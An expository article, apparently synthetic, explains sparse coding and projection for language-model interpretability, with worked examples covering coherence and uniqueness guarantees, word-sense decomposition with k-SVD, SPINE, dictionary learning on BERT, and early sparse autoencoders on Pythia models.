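# Sparse Coding and Projection in the Representations of Language Models

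## Sparse codes and projection: definitions and a worked example

Sparse coding describes a vector, or list of numbers, as a weighted sum of a few building blocks from a large set. The method was developed in neuroscience and signal processing, where the vectors represented image patches or stretches of sound. Researchers now apply it to the internal states of large language models. They hope that each building block stands for one concept, so that a state of several thousand opaque numbers can be described by a short list of concepts that a person can name.

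A state is rarely an exact sum of a few building blocks, so we also need a projection, a rule that maps the state to the nearest point that is such a sum. Projection onto flat sets (lines and planes through the origin) is standard linear algebra. Projection onto the set of sparse sums is harder to compute and less well behaved, and methods for language models differ considerably in how they compute or approximate it.

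### The model

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model holds one vector, called an activation, for each token position. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the activation and adds the result back to it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore write the activation as a running sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Its parts are the outputs of network components, and nothing in the architecture makes them correspond to concepts.

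Sparse coding looks for a different set of parts. Let x be an activation with d entries. The model is

x ≈ Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Here D is the dictionary, a matrix with m columns, and each column dᵢ is an atom. The list of weights z is the code. Most weights are zero, and the support of the code is the set of atoms with nonzero weights. We write ‖z‖₀ for the size of the support, so the sparsity constraint is ‖z‖₀ ≤ k for some small sparsity level k. Atoms have length 1 by convention, since otherwise one could halve a weight by doubling its atom, and the size of the weights would be arbitrary.

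In most applications the dictionary is overcomplete, with more atoms than the space has dimensions (m > d). The atoms are then not a basis in the strict sense of linear algebra, although people often call them one. The vectors of a basis are linearly independent, and every point has exactly one set of coordinates in it. When an overcomplete dictionary spans the space, Dz = x has infinitely many solutions, so we need a further criterion to choose among them.

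Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009), in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, review different ways to choose a code. The classical choice is the code with the smallest sum of squared weights. It always exists, is unique, and is given by z = D⁺x, where D⁺ = Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse of D. But this code usually spreads a little weight over nearly every atom, which makes it useless as a short list of concepts. Sparse coding instead minimises the number of non-zero weights. The standard tools of convex optimisation no longer apply to this problem, because a count jumps from 0 to 1 where a square changes smoothly. Bruckstein and colleagues also note that real data seldom has an exact code with many strict zeros. The model therefore uses ≈, and in practice one accepts some error in exchange for a shorter code.

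### Where the idea comes from

Engineers used sparse descriptions long before anyone applied them to neural networks. The JPEG image format rewrites blocks of pixels as sums of cosine waves, most of whose weights are close to zero, and discards the small ones. Its successor, JPEG-2000, uses wavelets, which are short localised ripples, and needs fewer bits for the same accuracy on many images. Bruckstein and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to the wavelet weights being sparser. The best atoms depend on the signal. Sinusoids suit music with strong harmonics, while wavelets suit pictures with sharp edges. For a signal that mixes the two kinds of content, it makes sense to use a dictionary that contains both sets of atoms. If each set is complete on its own, the combined dictionary is overcomplete.

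In these cases a person designed the atoms. Atoms can also be learned from data, which matters more for language models. Olshausen and Field did this with natural images in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996). They wanted to explain why each simple cell in the mammalian visual cortex responds to a small region of the visual field, to edges at one orientation and to structure at one range of spatial scales. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) reports that the earlier work showed that a strategy of producing sparse activity in response to natural images can account for these properties. The later paper focuses on the overcomplete case, in which the atoms overlap and are not independent of one another.

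Principal components are the mutually perpendicular directions along which a data set varies most, and for a fixed number of directions they rebuild the data with the smallest squared error. Another paper by Olshausen and Field (1996) shows the principal components of 8 × 8 patches from natural scenes, which do not give a full set of receptive fields resembling those of simple cells. So sparsity, rather than good reconstruction, led to the cells' properties.

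### Concepts as directions, and more concepts than dimensions

Two hypotheses motivate the step from images to language models. The first, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. If φ is the direction for some concept, its inner product with an activation x (the sum of the products of their matching entries) measures roughly how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to x pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, in which only some concepts are best represented this way, from a strong version, in which all are. In the strong version, an activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions, which is the sparse coding model without the sparsity.

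The evidence favours the weak version. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts from activations, and researchers have made targeted changes to models' behaviour by adding a single direction. But Barez and colleagues list concepts that spread over several interacting subspaces, and algorithms inside models that depend on nonlinear transformations. They treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. They also caution that finding a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests does not show that this direction is the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one, and the same caution applies to every dictionary.

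The other hypothesis, superposition, is that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so the concept directions have to overlap. But the overlaps can be small in high dimensions. Bruckstein and colleagues report that for random dictionaries, the largest overlap between two atoms typically shrinks in proportion to √(log(dm)/d) as d grows.

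Small overlaps are harmless only if few concepts are active together. Suppose x = Dz exactly, with atoms of length 1, and someone tries to read off the weight of atom i by taking its inner product with x. The result is

dᵢ·x = zᵢ + Σⱼ zⱼ(dᵢ·dⱼ), where j runs over the other atoms.

The sum is interference from the rest of the code. If k atoms are active and no two atoms have an inner product above μ in size, the interference on an active atom is at most (k − 1)μ times the largest weight. With ten active atoms and overlaps up to 0.01, that is 9% of the largest weight, which a network could plausibly tolerate. With a thousand active atoms, the bound exceeds the signal. Superposition therefore works better when the code is sparse. A model that packed in many concepts and used most of them at once would have trouble reading any of them, unless the interference happened to cancel.

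Superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models. The main evidence for it is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, as one would expect if many directions have to share a few axes. But Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which such mixed neurons arise even though there are no more concepts than neurons. They also point out that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions where there is no superposition.

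### Why sparsity gives the axes a meaning

Suppose that someone has found a dictionary D and codes z that rebuild every activation perfectly. This alone says nothing about whether the atoms are the right ones. Take any invertible matrix R with m rows and m columns. Then

x = Dz = (DR)(R⁻¹z).

For any invertible matrix R, the dictionary DR and the code R⁻¹z reconstruct exactly the same x as D and z. Infinitely many dictionaries therefore have the same reconstruction error, and most of them have atoms that are arbitrary mixtures of the original ones.

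Suppose the atoms are the two axes of the plane, and the data consist of points on one axis or the other, such as (3, 0) and (0, 2). Each point then has a code with a single non-zero weight. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the codes become (2.12, −2.12) and (1.41, 1.41). These still reconstruct the points perfectly, but each has two non-zero weights. Reconstruction error alone therefore can't distinguish the two sets of axes, while counting non-zero weights favours the original set.

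In general, the only changes R that keep every k-sparse code k-sparse (for k below m) are those that reorder and rescale the atoms. When k = 1, for example, a code with one non-zero entry must still have exactly one after the change, so each column of R⁻¹ must have a single non-zero entry. If the atoms' length is fixed at 1, the only rescaling still possible is flipping an atom's sign, and requiring non-negative weights rules that out too.

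The argument is stronger for language models because the residual stream's coordinate axes have no special meaning. Barez and colleagues contrast the residual stream with the hidden layer of a transformer's feed-forward blocks, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and so distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions. No such operation acts on the residual stream, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights that read from and write to it, and preserve the relevant computation. The individual coordinates are therefore no better candidates for concepts than any other set of directions. Sparse coding instead uses the statistics of the data to choose a set.

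The rotation argument explains why sparsity can select a dictionary, but it doesn't show that the model computes with the selected atoms. Some dictionary will always be the sparsest for a given collection of activations, whether or not the model uses its atoms. Showing that the model uses them requires separate tests.

### Linear projection

Let U be a subspace, for instance a line or a plane through the origin, and let B be a matrix whose columns are independent and span U. The linear projection onto U is multiplication by the matrix

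P = B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀ = BB⁺.

The point Px is the point of U closest to x, and the remainder x − Px is perpendicular to U. Projecting a second time changes nothing, so P² = P. The map is also linear, so the projection of a sum is the sum of the projections. When U is a line along a vector u of length 1, Px = (u·x)u. Projecting out the direction u means keeping only the remainder x − (u·x)u. Researchers do this to remove a suspected concept direction from an activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

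The atoms of an overcomplete dictionary together span the whole space, so the projection P onto their span is the identity and leaves every activation unchanged. The dictionary restricts the projection only if the number of atoms used is limited.

### Sparse projection

Let Sₖ be the set of all weighted sums of at most k atoms. Each choice of k atoms spans a subspace, and Sₖ is the union of these subspaces. The sparse projection Πₖ maps x to the nearest point of Sₖ. If the weights must be non-negative, each choice of k atoms gives a cone instead, and Sₖ is a union of cones. For two atoms, the cone is the wedge between them rather than the full plane through them.

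Three unit-length atoms in the plane illustrate this map: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). For k = 1, the set S₁ consists of three lines through the origin, and Π₁ projects x onto the closest one. A point already on one of the lines stays where it is, so applying Π₁ twice is the same as applying it once. Sparse projection shares this property with linear projection.

Projection onto S₁ is not linear, however. Both d₁ and d₂ are in S₁, so each projects to itself. Their sum, (1, 1), lies on none of the three lines. Its inner products with the atoms are 1, 1 and 1.4, so its nearest point in S₁ is 1.4·d₃ = (0.84, 1.12). This differs from the sum of the two projections, which is (1, 1), and uses an atom that appears in neither of them.

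The projection can also fail to be unique. The point (1.6, 0.8) is at a distance of 0.8 from both the line through d₁ and the line through d₃, and its nearest points on them are (1.6, 0) and (0.96, 1.28). Close to this tie, the point (1.6, 0.79) projects onto the d₁ line and (1.6, 0.81) onto the d₃ line, so changing the input by 0.02 moves the projection by about 1.43. If atoms are meant to represent concepts, two almost identical activations can receive different concept labels just because they fall on opposite sides of a tie.

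The difficulty is choosing the support, because the best choice depends on x and there are very many candidates. With 32,768 atoms and k = 10, there are about 4 × 10³⁸. Once the k atoms are fixed, and if weights may have either sign, the formula above gives the ordinary linear projection onto their span. If weights must be non-negative, the map onto a single cone is no longer linear, but the cone is convex, so the nearest point is still unique and moves continuously with x.

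Checking every possible set of atoms is impractical, and Bruckstein and colleagues report that finding the sparsest exact code is NP-hard in general. This means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Finding the best k-atom approximation is at least as hard, because computing it for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stopping at the first k with zero error, would give the sparsest exact code. The problem is easy if the atoms are mutually perpendicular, because the inner products are then the weights, and keeping the k largest in absolute value gives the exact answer. When atoms overlap, one has to rely on approximate algorithms or on encoders that predict the code in a single pass.

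### One point, several codes

Now take the point x = (2.2, 1.6) and the same three atoms. Its inner products with d₁, d₂ and d₃ are 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6. The largest belongs to d₃, so the best approximation with one atom is 2.6·d₃ = (1.56, 2.08), which misses x by 0.8. With two atoms there is no error at all, because

x = d₁ + 2·d₃.

The weights in this code are 1, 0 and 2, which differ considerably from the inner products. Atom d₂ has a weight of 0 but an inner product of 1.6 with x, all of it interference from d₃, which has a weight of 2 and an overlap of 0.8 with d₂. The inner product for d₁ is its true weight of 1 plus 2 × 0.6 from d₃. Using the two largest inner products directly as weights would give the right support here but produce (3.76, 2.08), which misses x by about 1.63, about twice the error of using d₃ alone.

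Other codes also reproduce x exactly. Because 0.6·d₁ + 0.8·d₂ − d₃ = 0, adding any multiple of (0.6, 0.8, −1) to a code leaves the point unchanged. Adding all such multiples to the code (1, 0, 2) gives all the exact codes of x, and four of them are worth comparing.

| Code | Weights on d₁, d₂, d₃ | Atoms used | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ + 2·d₃ | 1, 0, 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
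| 2.2·d₁ + 1.6·d₂ | 2.2, 1.6, 0 | 2 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| −1.33·d₂ + 3.67·d₃ | 0, −1.33, 3.67 | 2 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Pseudoinverse code | 1.42, 0.56, 1.30 | 3 | 3.28 | 4.02 |

The pseudoinverse code has the smallest sum of squares and uses every atom. Requiring non-negative weights rules out the code built from d₂ and d₃, which has a negative weight because x lies outside the wedge between those two atoms. This leaves d₁ + 2·d₃ and 2.2·d₁ + 1.6·d₂. Both are exact and use two atoms, so they can't be ranked by the number of atoms.

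The sum of absolute weights does distinguish the two codes, since it is 3.0 for d₁ + 2·d₃ and 3.8 for 2.2·d₁ + 1.6·d₂. No other exact code of x has a sum below 3.0. This sum, written ‖z‖₁, is the standard substitute for the count of non-zero weights. It is convex, so ordinary optimisation software can minimise it, and Bruckstein and colleagues describe minimising it as in some sense the closest convex problem to the original one.

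d₁ + 2·d₃ may not be the correct description. Suppose d₁, d₂ and d₃ stood for three concepts, and the model had produced x by writing 2.2 units of the d₁ concept and 1.6 units of the d₂ concept. Minimising the sum of weights would then return a wrong answer that includes a strong d₃ concept that was never there, and nothing in x could reveal the mistake. The preference for a small sum is an assumption about how activations arise, and in this example it alone determines which description is chosen.

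### Coherence and the uniqueness condition

The ambiguity arises because the atoms overlap too much for codes of this length. A dictionary's coherence μ measures this overlap as the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms of length 1. In the example, the three pairs have inner products 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so μ = 0.8. A dictionary of mutually perpendicular atoms has μ = 0, and an overcomplete one always has μ above 0.

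Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, turned coherence into a guarantee for arbitrary dictionaries, where earlier work had treated pairs of bases. If x has an exact code with k atoms and

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2,

then no other exact code of x uses as few atoms. The proof that Bruckstein and colleagues give is short. Suppose that two different codes z and z′ both give x. Then D(z − z′) = 0, so the atoms that appear in either code include a set that is linearly dependent. Let s be the size of the smallest dependent set in the dictionary (its "spark"). The supports of z and z′ must together contain at least s atoms, counting shared ones twice, so if one code uses fewer than s/2 the other has to use more. It remains to bound s. A group of p atoms with overlaps of at most μ is certainly independent as long as (p − 1)μ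 is below 1, because each atom's product with itself, which is 1, then outweighs the sum of its overlaps with the others. Hence s is at least 1 + 1/μ, and half of that is the condition.

For the three atoms the bound is (1 + 1/0.8)/2 = 1.125, so the guarantee covers only one-atom codes. Because x needs two atoms, its two competing codes do not contradict the theorem. No rearrangement of the atoms would extend the guarantee to k = 2. The coherence of m atoms in d dimensions is at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))), which is 0.5 for three atoms in the plane, so the bound can rise only to 1.5. The guarantee fails at k = 2 because any two independent atoms span the plane, so S₂ is the whole plane and every point counts as sparse.

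The same condition, k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, also guarantees that the code with the smallest sum of absolute weights is the sparsest code. Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, but when the condition holds, standard software can find it by minimizing this sum.

Uniqueness is guaranteed for more active atoms in high dimensions, but for fewer than one might hope. In a space of 4,096 dimensions with 32,768 atoms, the lower bound on coherence is about 0.0146, and even a dictionary that attained it would guarantee uniqueness only up to k = 34. Coherence depends only on the worst pair of atoms, so one pair with an inner product of 1/3 reduces the guarantee to k = 1 for the whole dictionary. A dictionary with separate atoms for closely related concepts could easily contain such a pair.

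The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Using s directly gives a much better result: for atoms with random Gaussian entries, s equals d + 1, so every exact code with up to d/2 atoms (2,048 in this example) is the sparsest one. But computing s for a particular dictionary again requires a search over subsets of atoms.

Both results also assume that the dictionary is known and that the code reconstructs the vector exactly. For activations, however, the dictionary usually has to be learned along with the codes, and reconstruction leaves an error, so several quite different supports may fit almost as well as the best one.

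## Word vectors as sums of a few atoms

Before transformers, language software commonly represented each word by one fixed vector of a few hundred numbers, called a word vector or word embedding. Training methods such as word2vec and GloVe compute these vectors from the words that occur near each other in a large body of text, so words used in similar surroundings get similar vectors. An ambiguous word such as "tie" has only one vector, even though it can refer to a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2018) claimed that this vector is roughly a sum of the vectors of the separate senses, and that sparse coding can separate the sum into its parts.

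### Why senses add up

Suppose someone went through the whole corpus by hand, replaced each "tie" with tie₁, tie₂ or tie₃ according to its sense, and trained a vector for each. The claim is that the ordinary vector is approximately

v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃),

with non-negative weights. This is surprising, because word2vec and GloVe fit their vectors by nonlinear optimisation, which gives no obvious reason for senses to add.

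The argument assumes a simple model of text in which each short stretch has a topic, represented by a vector c, and the probability of a word w is proportional to exp(c·v(w)). From this, Arora and colleagues derive that a word's vector is approximately a fixed linear map A applied to the average vector of the words around it. If 70% of the occurrences of "tie" concern clothing and 30% concern matches, that average is 0.7 times the clothing average plus 0.3 times the match average. Because A is linear, the vector for "tie" is approximately a sum of the vectors for its two senses, weighted by their relative frequencies. A sense with 1% of the uses therefore adds only 1% of its own vector to the sum, and the errors in the approximation could easily be larger than that.

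To test the claim, they merged random pairs of words into single artificial words, retrained the vectors, and compared the artificial words' vectors with the predicted sums. The average cosine similarity (the inner product after scaling both vectors to length 1) was about 0.9 with ten pairs and still 0.75 to 0.77 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary.

For real words, they estimated a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in WordNet, a lexical database. The average cosine between a word's vector and the subspace spanned by its sense vectors was 0.72 to 0.76. This is far above chance, since a random vector in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the span of three others. But a cosine of 0.74 leaves about 45% of the squared length outside the span. Some of this shortfall may come from errors in the sense vectors, since each was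 estimated from only a paragraph of dictionary text.

### Learning the atoms with k-SVD

The vector v(tie) alone doesn't determine the sense vectors, but the other words in the vocabulary narrow them down. The clothing sense of "tie", for example, should resemble "shoe" and "jacket". Arora and colleagues therefore fit all words jointly, looking for m atoms such that every word vector is close to a weighted sum of at most k of them. They set m much smaller than the number of words, so words must share atoms. An atom used in the vectors of many garments can then represent the clothing sense of "tie".

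Both the atoms and the codes are unknown, and the joint problem is not convex. They used k-SVD, an algorithm that Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, had introduced for signals such as image patches. It starts from some initial dictionary and alternates between two stages:

1. Hold the dictionary fixed and find a code with at most k atoms for each vector. This is the sparse projection defined earlier, so in practice one uses an approximation. A common greedy method picks the atom with the largest inner product with what remains of the vector, refits the weights, and repeats until it has k atoms.
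2. Update the atoms one at a time. For a given atom, take only the vectors whose codes use it, and subtract what all the other atoms contribute to them. Then replace the atom with the direction that best fits these remainders, and replace its weights to match. A standard matrix factorisation, the singular value decomposition (SVD), gives both at once.

For example, suppose two vectors use the atom (1, 0) and have remainders (3, 1) and (1, 3). The best weights on this atom are 3 and 1, which give a total squared error of 1 + 9 = 10. The SVD replaces the atom with (0.71, 0.71) and sets both weights to 2.83, which reduces the error to 4.

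The SVD is restricted to vectors that already use the atom because it would otherwise give nearly every vector some weight on the atom, and the codes would stop being sparse. The second stage therefore can't add an atom to a code, so the algorithm has to keep returning to the first stage. If k is 1 and the weight is fixed at 1, the procedure becomes ordinary k-means clustering, where each atom is the mean of its group. Sparse coding of words is therefore a kind of clustering where one word can belong to several clusters to different degrees.

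If the first stage found the best codes, the error could never rise and the algorithm would settle in a local minimum. With approximate codes this is not guaranteed, although Aharon and colleagues report that the algorithm converged in all their experiments. They also found that it helped to replace atoms that few vectors used, or that nearly duplicated another atom, with the data vector that the dictionary represented worst.

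### What the atoms captured

Arora and colleagues used 300-dimensional vectors from three billion tokens of Wikipedia, with about 2,000 atoms and at most five per word. Varying the limit, for instance with a word's frequency, did not improve the results. A higher limit often added atoms with small weights that were indistinguishable from noise. Most weights were non-negative, although nothing required them to be.

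One can get a sense of an atom's meaning from the words whose vectors are closest to it. These are the five atoms for "tie":

- trousers, blouse, waistcoat
- season, teams, winning
- scoreline, goalless, equaliser
- wires, cables, wiring
- operatic, soprano, mezzo

The clothing and drawn-match senses are easy to recognise. But two atoms concern sport, and the opera atom looks like an error. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the last atom or two are often mistakes.

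We can't rely on the coherence condition from the previous section to justify this decomposition. It covers five-atom codes only if they are exact and no two atoms have an inner product of 1/9 or more, but these codes are approximate, and two atoms about sport could easily exceed that limit. Aharon and colleagues could test k-SVD on artificial data because they knew the true atoms and could count how many it recovered. Word vectors have no known true atoms to compare against, so Arora and colleagues instead reran the algorithm from different random starting points. A large fraction of the atoms in one run had a very close counterpart in another, so the dictionary was at least fairly stable. They excluded about 100 atoms that seemed to have no meaning.

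They also devised a test called the police lineup, using 200 ambiguous words with 704 senses in total. College students described each sense with eight related words, such as "handle", "cutting" and "wood" for the tool sense of "axe". The algorithm received an ambiguous word and 20 candidate senses, and had to pick out the word's true senses from decoys taken from other words. When it picked four, 65% of its picks were right (precision) and it found 75% of the true senses (recall). Random picks would give about 18% precision and 20% recall. Graduate students who were not native speakers, with 7 to 10 years of English, did about as well as the algorithm.

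This supports the view that word vectors contain information about separate senses. It's weaker evidence for the atoms themselves. Because 2,000 atoms are too few to distinguish all the senses in WordNet, the scoring rule also compared each candidate directly with the original word vector, so the result depends on both the atoms and the original vector.

### Making the dimensions readable

Arora and colleagues took some of their inspiration from *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), which had a different aim. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues wanted word vectors whose individual dimensions a person could read. They learned a dictionary and codes by minimising the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, then used the codes as the new word vectors. In a variant with non-negative weights, each update ends with a projection to the nearest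 code that has no negative entries, which sets any negative entries to zero.

With GloVe as input, each word's 300 numbers became 3,000, of which 91% were zero. Each word therefore had about 270 active atoms on average, compared with at most five in the codes for word senses. Exact codes for a random dictionary in 300 dimensions are unique up to 150 atoms, well below this average. The new vectors still raised the average score across seven language tasks and four kinds of word vector from 71.0 to 75.2, though some of the gain may come from giving the classifiers more features.

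To measure readability, they used the word-intrusion test, which Chang, Gerrish and colleagues introduced for topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009). The experimenter picks one dimension and takes the four words that score highest on it, then adds an intruder that scores low on this dimension but high on another. A judge sees the five words in random order and has to find the intruder. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". This should be easy if the dimension has a recognisable meaning. Judges found the intruder 57% of the time for the original vectors and 71% for the sparse ones, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

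Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, kept the aim but replaced sparse coding with a sparse autoencoder. A single layer computes 1,000 values between 0 and 1 from the word vector, and a second layer rebuilds the vector from them. Apart from reconstruction error, the training loss has two terms. One penalises any unit whose average value over all words exceeds 0.15, and the other, z(1 − z), pushes each value z towards 0 or 1. They ran the intrusion test on 300 randomly chosen dimensions per method and took the majority vote of three judges. The scores are percentages of intruders found:

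| Starting vectors | Original | Method of Faruqui and colleagues | SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 22.97 | 28.18 | 68.35 |
| word2vec | 26.08 | 41.75 | 74.83 |

The older method scores much lower here than the 71% in its own paper, but the two numbers aren't comparable because Faruqui and colleagues tested only the 25 dimensions with the highest variance for each kind of vector. Random sampling represents a whole dictionary better. The comparison also favours SPINE somewhat, because Subramanian and colleagues tuned it on an automatic measure of whether a dimension's top words belong together, which is close to what the intrusion test measures. The settings for the older method came from a word-similarity task.

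Greater readability could also hurt performance. SPINE improved on the original GloVe vectors in six of seven tasks but on word2vec in only three. With 2,000 or more units, the dimensions became easier to interpret, but performance on the tasks fell severely. Subramanian and colleagues give the extreme case of one unit per word, which is perfectly readable but loses all information about how words relate. So a high intrusion score doesn't by itself show that a dictionary has found the right parts.

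Choosing atoms that already have names avoids the labelling problem. *Word Equations* (2020) describes words with a dictionary of other words and grammatical features. Its code for "carbon" has 20 terms, including 0.79 of "nitrogen", 0.3 of "fossil" and −0.38 of a capitalisation feature. Named atoms don't guarantee sensible codes, however. For example, the code for "reefs" includes a tiny negative weight on "witches".

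### From words to words in context

All of these methods decompose a fixed vector. *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) likewise writes word vectors as combinations of more elementary factors. In one such code, "apple" is 0.22 "mobile & IT", 0.16 "fruit", 0.11 "organism", 0.09 "dessert" and 0.42 "other". The code is the same in a recipe and in a phone review, so it includes the word's possible senses but does not identify which one is in use. A transformer's activation depends on the surrounding text, so its code could in principle contain only the sense that applies.

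*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied this approach to BERT, a transformer with 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations. Yun and colleagues learned a single dictionary for all layers, with non-negative weights. They expected the same atoms to be useful in every layer because the residual stream is a running sum. Bruno Olshausen, whose work on natural images began this line of research, coauthored both this paper and the 2019 one.

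At layer 0, atom 30 has the same average weight on the word "left" whether "left" is a verb (as in "he left the house") or something else. By layer 4, the weight reflects context well enough to nearly separate the two uses on its own. A classifier using only this weight identifies the verb with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech. The comparison slightly favors the atom, since Yun and colleagues selected it for this word, while the fine-tuned model has to label every word.

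Other atoms are harder to name. Yun and colleagues labeled atom 13 as a measurement followed by its conversion in brackets. The label fits 95.5% of the 200 strongest examples at layer 10 but none at layers 4 and 6, where brackets and numbers seem to be enough to activate the atom. They labeled atom 35 "consecutive adjectives" and tested the label by editing a line from an album review. The atom's weight was 9.5 for the original line, 7.8 after they removed three of its four listed adjectives, and 6.2 when they kept a full list but made the adjectives neutral. If the atom stood for lists of adjectives, its weight should have been higher for the neutral list than for the shortened line. The weights fit a concept closer to "evaluative language in reviews".

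These experiments vary the text and measure the atoms' weights, but they don't test whether changing an atom's weight inside BERT changes BERT's output. They therefore don't show whether BERT uses the atoms. The codes were also slow to compute. Yun and colleagues ran an iterative solver for 1,000 steps on each batch of 200 activations, whereas an encoder like SPINE's needs a single pass.

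## Sparse autoencoders on language models, up to Claude 3 Sonnet

Solving for each code separately takes a lot of computation when the dictionary has millions of atoms and training uses billions of activations, so researchers who wanted dictionaries for larger models turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These resemble SPINE but take a transformer's activation as input instead of a word vector. Papers on SAEs usually call the entries of the code "features". We call them latents, because "feature" can also mean the concept that a latent is supposed to detect.

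### From activation to code and back

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, computes the code

z = ReLU(Wx + b).

The matrix W has one row per latent, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = Dz + c = c + z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ,

where c is a fixed vector and the columns of D are the atoms. Each latent therefore has two vectors: a row of W, which detects it, and an atom, which it adds to the reconstruction.

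Training adjusts W, b, D and c by gradient descent to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

over a large set of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by the length of its atom, and λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. The factor ‖dᵢ‖, like a fixed atom length of 1, stops training from lowering the penalty merely by rescaling.

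The penalty also makes the weights too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose x − c is exactly 3 times an atom of length 1. With a weight of z, the loss is (3 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 3 − λ/2. If λ = 1, the best weight is 2.5, although 3 would reconstruct x perfectly. An atom whose true weight is below λ/2 gets a weight of 0.

The three atoms from the first section, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), show the encoder's limits. The point (2.2, 1.6) equals d₁ + 2·d₃, but its inner products with the atoms were the wrong weights. An encoder with rows (1, −0.75), (−1.33, 1) and (0, 1.25) gives scores of 1, −1.33 and 2, which ReLU turns into the correct code (1, 0, 2). The same rows work for every non-negative sum of d₁ and d₃. But for d₂ + d₃ = (0.6, 1.8) they give (0, 1, 2.25), where the last weight should be 1. No choice of rows is right for both kinds of sum, because the row for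 d₃ would have to be perpendicular to both d₁ and d₂, and no non-zero row is. A trained encoder is therefore a compromise between inputs, and the amortisation gap is how much worse its codes are than those found by solving for each input separately.

### Recovering known directions

Nobody knows the true atoms of a language model, if there are any, so the first test used synthetic data. In 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions and built each data point as a weighted sum of about five of them. An SAE trained only on the data points recovered the directions almost completely. It still did so when the penalty varied by nearly a factor of ten, and when the SAE had several times more atoms than there were true directions. When the penalty was too small, the SAE still reconstructed the data well, but its atoms no longer matched the true directions,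 as the rotation argument predicts.

However, Sharkey and colleagues had generated these data under the same assumptions that an SAE makes, so the data suited the method. The results looked different when they trained SAEs on a small transformer. They matched each atom of a smaller dictionary to its closest atom in a larger one, and the average cosine similarity never exceeded about 0.4. They presented the work as preliminary.

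### Small language models

Motivated by this experiment, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied SAEs to two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Their encoder was simpler than the one above because it used the atoms themselves as its rows, which halved the memory required. Training one SAE took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

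With thousands of latents, human judges can't inspect every one, so Cunningham and colleagues used an automated method that Bills and colleagues had introduced earlier that year:

1. Run fragments of 64 tokens through the model and record the latent's value on each token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the twenty fragments with the highest values, and ask it to describe what the latent responds to.
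3. Give GPT-3.5 this description and ask it to predict the latent's value on each token of ten other fragments, five with high values and five chosen at random.
4. Take the correlation between the predicted and actual values as the latent's score.

Scores varied widely among the first few latents in one dictionary. The description "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while one about legal terms and court references scored 0.19. The description "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning that predictions based on it were worse than chance.

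On average, the latents scored far higher than random directions, principal components or individual coordinates of the residual stream, but this advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 of Pythia-70M, the fifth of its six layers, the latents did about as well as directions from independent component analysis, an older method that looks for directions with strongly non-Gaussian values. In the last layer, they scored barely higher than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well there, or that the scoring method may miss latents whose meaning lies in their effect on the output.

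They also changed latents inside the model, which Yun and colleagues had not done with BERT. One latent fires mostly on apostrophes. Removing its contribution mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as expected if it helps the model complete words like "let's". In another experiment, Pythia-410M had to complete a sentence in which Alice gives a snack to someone, and the answer was "Bob". They recorded the latents' values on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", then copied some of them into the original run. They needed to copy fewer latents than principal components to bring its predictions equally close to those for the "Vanessa" version.

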